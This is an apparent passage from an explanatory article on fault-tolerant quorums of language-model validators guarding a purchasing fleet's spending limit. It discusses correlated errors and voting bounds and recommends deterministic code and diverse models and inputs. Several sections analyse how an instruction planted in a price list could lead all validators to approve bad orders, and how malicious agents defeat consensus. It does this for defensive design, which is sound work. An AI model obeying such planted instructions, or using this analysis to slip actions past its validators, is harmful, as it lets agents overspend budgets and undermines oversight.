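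The company could make a similar correction by issuing stamps for only $192,000, so that average spending stays within $250,000 even if every agent cheats. On days when no agent cheats, it would be unable to use $58,000 of its budget. Spending could still exceed $250,000 on any particular day, because the 1.3 is an average. Actual reuse will probably be close to the average over billions of emails, but 250 stamps are too few for that.

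Suppose the fleet uses forty nodes, assigns three to each stamp, and each node is bad with an independent probability of 0.1. The chance that all three of a stamp's nodes are bad is then 1 in 1,000. With 250 stamps of $1,000 each, the chance that at least one stamp has three bad nodes is about 22%. A cheating agent can spend such a stamp once at each of the forty portals, for a total of $40,000. With fifty stamps of $5,000 each, the chance falls to about 5%, but a single stamp could then pay for $200,000 of goods.

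If the goods can't be returned, finding the reused stamp the next morning doesn't recover the money. Mohammadi writes that a budget that agents can spend twice "provides telemetry rather than control". That is a fair warning about final purchases, but it understates the control stamps provide a little, since DQE refuses most reuse before any harm is done. Stamps are better suited to actions that are numerous, inexpensive and individually harmless, such as the emails a fleet sends or the web pages it requests.

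## Does the one-third bound hold when the replicas or validators are AI agents?

The one-third bound is a theorem about quorums, and it applies to AI agents as much as to file servers. If at most f of 3f + 1 members are faulty and the rest follow the protocol, the guarantees hold. It is less certain that at most f agents will be faulty.

The one-third bound doesn't require faults to be independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) notes that the Byzantine model already allows faulty members to coordinate or collude. Independence matters when a designer chooses f, the number of faulty members to tolerate. The usual reasoning is that each member seldom fails, so many failures at once must be very rare. This can be badly wrong for agents that use the same model or read the same price list.

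### Ten validators and one planted instruction

Suppose ten language-model validators review the purchasing fleet's orders, and each order needs seven approvals. This design tolerates three faulty validators. Suppose also that each validator has a 5% chance of misjudging a given order, independently of the others. Adding up the probabilities of zero, one, two and three faults shows that the probability of at least four is

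1 − (0.59874 + 0.31512 + 0.07463 + 0.01048) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 2% chance that all ten validators read the same planted instruction and obey it. The probability of exceeding the bound becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

A larger group protects well against independent faults but does almost nothing about the shared one.

| Validators | Faults tolerated | Chance of exceeding the bound, independent faults only | With the shared instruction |
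| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

Exceeding the bound doesn't always cause harm. If only four of the ten validators wrongly approve a bad order, it doesn't pass, because it needs seven approvals. If faults were independent, seven or more validators would wrongly approve about one bad order in 12 million. The planted instruction raises that rate to one in 50.

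The 5% and 2% figures are invented for illustration. A company would have to find out how often its own validators fail and, above all, how often they fail together.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*The Six Sigma Agent* reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of two agents that used the same model, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the agents always fail together. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the system made the model's output more random, and to about 0.08 when the agents used models from different families. In the example with the planted instruction, the correlation between any two validators is about 0.28, so the example is not extreme by comparison.

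He and Yu cite further evidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling several answers can be no better than using one, and can amplify misconceptions that the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that the benefit of majority voting levels off, whereas it would have kept growing if errors were independent. The Code Triangle study of generated programs found that errors cluster and that mixing models reduces the problem but does not remove it.

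None of this work tested validators for a shared budget, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how often seven validators fail at once. The same average correlation could come from a rare event that affects all ten validators or from more common events that each affect three. Only the event that affects all ten could get a bad order approved by itself.

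### Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance

He and Yu propose a fault model for this problem, which they call Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance. It separates Byzantine validators, which may do anything, from validators that follow the protocol but judge wrongly. A validator of the second kind signs one vote, on time and in the right format, but the vote is mistaken. The bound f now covers only the Byzantine validators, and the model adds two quantities for the others:

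- e is the largest number of protocol-following validators that approve the same bad order. The true number may exceed e with probability at most δ.
- u is the largest number of protocol-following validators whose approval is missing for a good order, because they reject it, abstain, time out or give an answer that the system can't use. The true number may exceed u with probability at most ε.

With N validators and a threshold of q approvals, the design must satisfy three conditions:

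q > f + e

2q − N > f

q ≤ N − f − u

The first condition prevents a bad order from collecting enough approvals, even if every Byzantine validator supports it. The second makes quorums overlap enough to prevent two conflicting decisions. It doesn't contain e, because a mistaken validator that votes only once can't support both decisions. The third ensures that a good order can pass even if all the Byzantine validators refuse to vote.

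With ten validators and f = 3, the second condition requires at least seven approvals and the third allows at most 7 − u, so the threshold must be seven and u must be zero. If the three Byzantine validators stay silent, a single mistaken refusal blocks a good order. With f = 1, a threshold of six or seven tolerates e = 4 and u = 2.

The choice of δ can hide a shared cause. With the earlier probabilities and one Byzantine validator among the ten, e is only 2 if the company accepts a risk of δ = 5%, because the planted instruction's 2% chance fits within that risk. If the company lowers δ to 1%, e rises to 9 and the threshold would have to exceed ten, which is impossible with ten validators.

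He and Yu also prove that adding copies of one model can't remove such a risk. Suppose the copies can reach the threshold by themselves, and some event makes all of them approve the same bad order. The probability of a bad approval is then at least the probability of that event, however many more copies the company adds. They conclude that more agents improve fault tolerance only if they measurably reduce e or u.

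Invented figures for seven validators with f = 1 illustrate this. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so the threshold must be seven but can't exceed four. A mixed group has e = 2 and u = 1, so a threshold of five works. The example doesn't show whether mixing real models would lower e from 5 to 2.

Measuring e is the hard part. He and Yu suggest testing each group of validators on tasks with known answers, repeating the test after about 30 days, and withdrawing approval sooner if a model or tool changes. They acknowledge that a few hundred tasks can't support claims about one-in-a-million risks, and that an attacker may choose inputs after seeing the test.

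The attacker is the bigger problem for the purchasing fleet. A sample of ordinary orders is little help in estimating how often somebody will plant an instruction in a price list. He and Yu would either require a bound that holds for the worst input or count as Byzantine any validator that an attacker can influence. If one instruction can influence all ten validators, neither approach leaves a workable threshold. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumption fails than for calculating a safe number of validators.

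### Agents that fail to agree on a number

The fault models assume that honest members carry out the protocol correctly, which language-model agents may not do even without an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, reads their proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones hold the same number and that number was one of their starting values. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

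In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% succeeded. The agents used two open models from the Qwen3 family, and the larger one did much better.

| Condition, with no Byzantine agents | Runs that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Larger model, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
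| Larger model, no warning | 75.4% |

The warning made the agents less likely to agree although nobody was trying to stop them. It also roughly doubled the time they needed.

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents into a group with eight honest ones and ran each combination 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent caused the success rate to collapse. These agents were weaker than the theory allows because they had to send the same message to everyone. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely settled on a wrong number. In a purchasing fleet, a timeout would probably stop orders rather than let them exceed the limit.

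The experiment doesn't contradict the one-third bound, because the agents weren't running a Byzantine protocol. They had a goal and had to work out how to agree. Without faults, a very short program in which each agent sends its number to all the others and then adopts the lowest would succeed every time.

Both models are small by current standards, and Berdoz and colleagues tested only one Byzantine strategy. The gap between the two models suggests that a frontier model might do considerably better. But a company would need a success rate very close to 100%, and 75.4% is far below that, even on a task this easy.

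### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that groups of seven language-model agents often gave correct answers when six were malicious, although the classical bound allows only two.

In the first experiment, the agents answered ten maths questions and ten questions that required a safety judgement, then exchanged answers over several rounds. When every agent could communicate with every other, individual accuracy in maths rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, and the group was right 90% of the time. On the safety questions, the group was right 80% of the time, but this fell to 10% when all messages had to pass through a malicious central agent.

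The "malicious" agents appear to have been weaker models, not models designed to give wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues paired a stronger model with a weaker one, such as GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, and picked questions on which the two differed. The seven agents' initial accuracy was 62.9%, or an average of 4.4 correct answers per question. The one honest agent gave at most one of these, so the six malicious agents were right at least about 57% of the time, whereas Byzantine agents could have been wrong every time.

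In a later, harder experiment, all six malicious agents started with wrong answers, and the group still reached 100% accuracy when everyone could communicate. The method weighted each answer by the agent's confidence, which Zheng and colleagues estimated from the model's internal activations, using an estimator trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers. In effect, a trusted grader picked out the one good answer, so the group no longer depended on an honest majority. If the agents run on other companies' servers, those companies could supply false activations.

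Zheng and colleagues also tried asking the agents how confident they were. Lee and colleagues tested this version with an agent that always claimed full confidence, four strong honest agents and two weak ones. On thirty commonsense questions, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Accuracy stayed at 69.5% with Lee and colleagues' own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards the lowest-scoring ones.

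Their method can contain the liar because each agent can work out the answers alone. If six agents claim that 17 × 24 is 418, the seventh can redo the multiplication and ignore the others. The one-third bound applies to a harder problem, in which members must agree on information they can't derive themselves.

The fleet's balance is information of this kind. Suppose a replica restarts without its records and asks the other seven what the agents have spent today. Six report $200,000 and one reports $250,000. The replica can't determine which figure is right by reasoning, because the answer depends on which orders the agents placed. If the bank signed the missing $50,000 order, the honest replica that reported $250,000 can prove that the order exists, but a set of signed orders doesn't prove that there are no others.

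A hard spending limit has to hold every time, whatever the faulty members do. A group that is right 90% of the time on ten selected questions doesn't guarantee that, though it may be useful for checking invoices.

### Wrong answers are not crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* gives the same small task to several agents, and a central program chooses the most common answer. If that program is trustworthy, 2f + 1 agents are enough to outvote f wrong answers. The paper classifies wrong answers as crash faults, but if agents could fail only by crashing, f + 1 would be enough, because any answer that arrived would be correct.

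The larger problem is independence. For agents that each make errors at rate p, with a correlation of ρ between them, the paper gives the bound

group's error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate with independent errors + ρ × p.

The next table applies this to agents that are wrong 5% of the time, using the paper's correlation of 0.08 for different model families.

| Agents | Error rate if errors are independent | Bound with a correlation of 0.08 |
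| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.4% |

Five agents still make about a tenth as many errors as one, a worthwhile improvement, but adding eight more reduces errors very little. With thirteen agents, the bound allows about 4,000 errors per million actions, whereas the paper claims 3.4. The true rate could be lower than the bound, but the bound does not support the claim.

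The paper also states that eleven agents could meet the 3.4 target with a correlation of up to about 0.99, which seems to be an algebra mistake. By the paper's formula, eleven agents would miss the target even with independent errors, and thirteen could meet it only if the correlation stayed below about 0.00005.

The reported rate of 3.4 errors per million comes from three business applications, including invoice checks and customer support. Confirming with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3.4 per million would require checking nearly 900,000 actions, even if none of them contained an error.

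The voting program groups answers by similarity and accepts the largest group if it contains at least 60% of the answers. Otherwise, it asks more agents, up to thirteen in total. Three matching wrong answers out of five are therefore enough to win before the program asks another agent. A language model then selects the final answer from the winning group, which makes that model part of the trusted base. For an invoice amount, the program should compare the numbers exactly, because software that compares meanings may group $5,000 with $50,000.

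### Ordinary code for the protocol

The most effective remedy is to keep language models out of the protocol, because replicas have to be deterministic and language models aren't. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) also points out this mismatch. An ordinary program can number the requests, check signatures, count votes and add up the ledger. The agents then only send requests or give opinions.

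This works particularly well for a spending limit, because checking it takes only addition. Other rules, such as requiring each order to serve a real business purpose, need judgement. The company can let language-model validators block an order without letting their approval replace the check on the total. A planted instruction might then lead all ten to approve a useless $15,000 order, but it couldn't push the fleet's spending past $250,000.

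Ordinary programs also have correlated faults. If every replica runs the same code, one bug can make all of them calculate the wrong total. Separately written versions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions of a program failed together. Still, the company can test a short addition program much more thoroughly than it can test a language model, and text in an invoice is far less likely to change the program's behavior than the model's.

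### Different models and different operators

Where language models have to vote, using several different ones helps if the common cause affects only one of them. Suppose the ten validators use five models, two validators for each, and the planted instruction works on only one model. It then turns two validators instead of ten. The bound fails only if at least two of the other eight make a mistake as well, which has a probability of about 5.7%. The total risk is

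0.02 × 0.057 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%,

compared with 2.1% when the instruction works on everyone. If it works on all five models, the company gains nothing.

He and Yu warn that models from different providers may share training data, libraries or methods, and that validators may use the same search index or tools. The company should therefore test all its validators on the same bad orders and count how many approve each one, rather than rely on the number of different providers.

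Using different operators protects against other causes, such as a stolen administrator password or a faulty update. Adding different models can raise u, though, because some of them may be slower or less capable and so reject or miss more good orders. A higher u leaves the company fewer thresholds to choose from.

### Different inputs

Validators can also fail together because they all read the same false record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated three validators that decide whether to approve an unsafe action. In each faulty run, one source of evidence was wrong. The table gives the share of these runs in which the group approved the action.

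| Validators | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The results follow largely from how He and Yu programmed the simulation, which used no real language models. Each simulated validator had a fixed probability of being misled by false evidence. The comparison left out faults that affect a whole model family, so it couldn't have shown much benefit from using different models. The paper also describes 120 tasks for testing real models but reports no results from them.

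The underlying argument is still sound. He and Yu count how many separate faults it takes to reach enough validators to approve an action. If all ten of the fleet's validators read the same ledger, one false ledger can mislead them all. With three sources serving four, three and three validators, two false sources can produce the seven approvals needed. With four sources serving three, three, two and two, any two false sources reach at most six validators.

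Adding validators without raising the threshold doesn't help. If an order needs seven approvals and the company goes from ten validators to fifteen, any seven of the original ten can still approve it, and there are now more possible groups of seven.

For a disputed order, one validator could read the ledger, another the bank's payment records and a third the supplier's confirmation. These sources must be independent. If the bank's figures reach the validator through a spreadsheet that somebody fills in from the ledger, an error in the ledger will appear in both the ledger and the spreadsheet.

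Separate inputs also make some faults easier to notice. In the simulation with two required approvals, validators of the same model disagreed in 25.8% of cases when they shared evidence and in 90.8% when they didn't. The company could hold any order the validators disagree on until someone compares the records. But a bank payment may take a day to appear, so the validator that reads the bank's records would object to some valid refunds and recent purchases.
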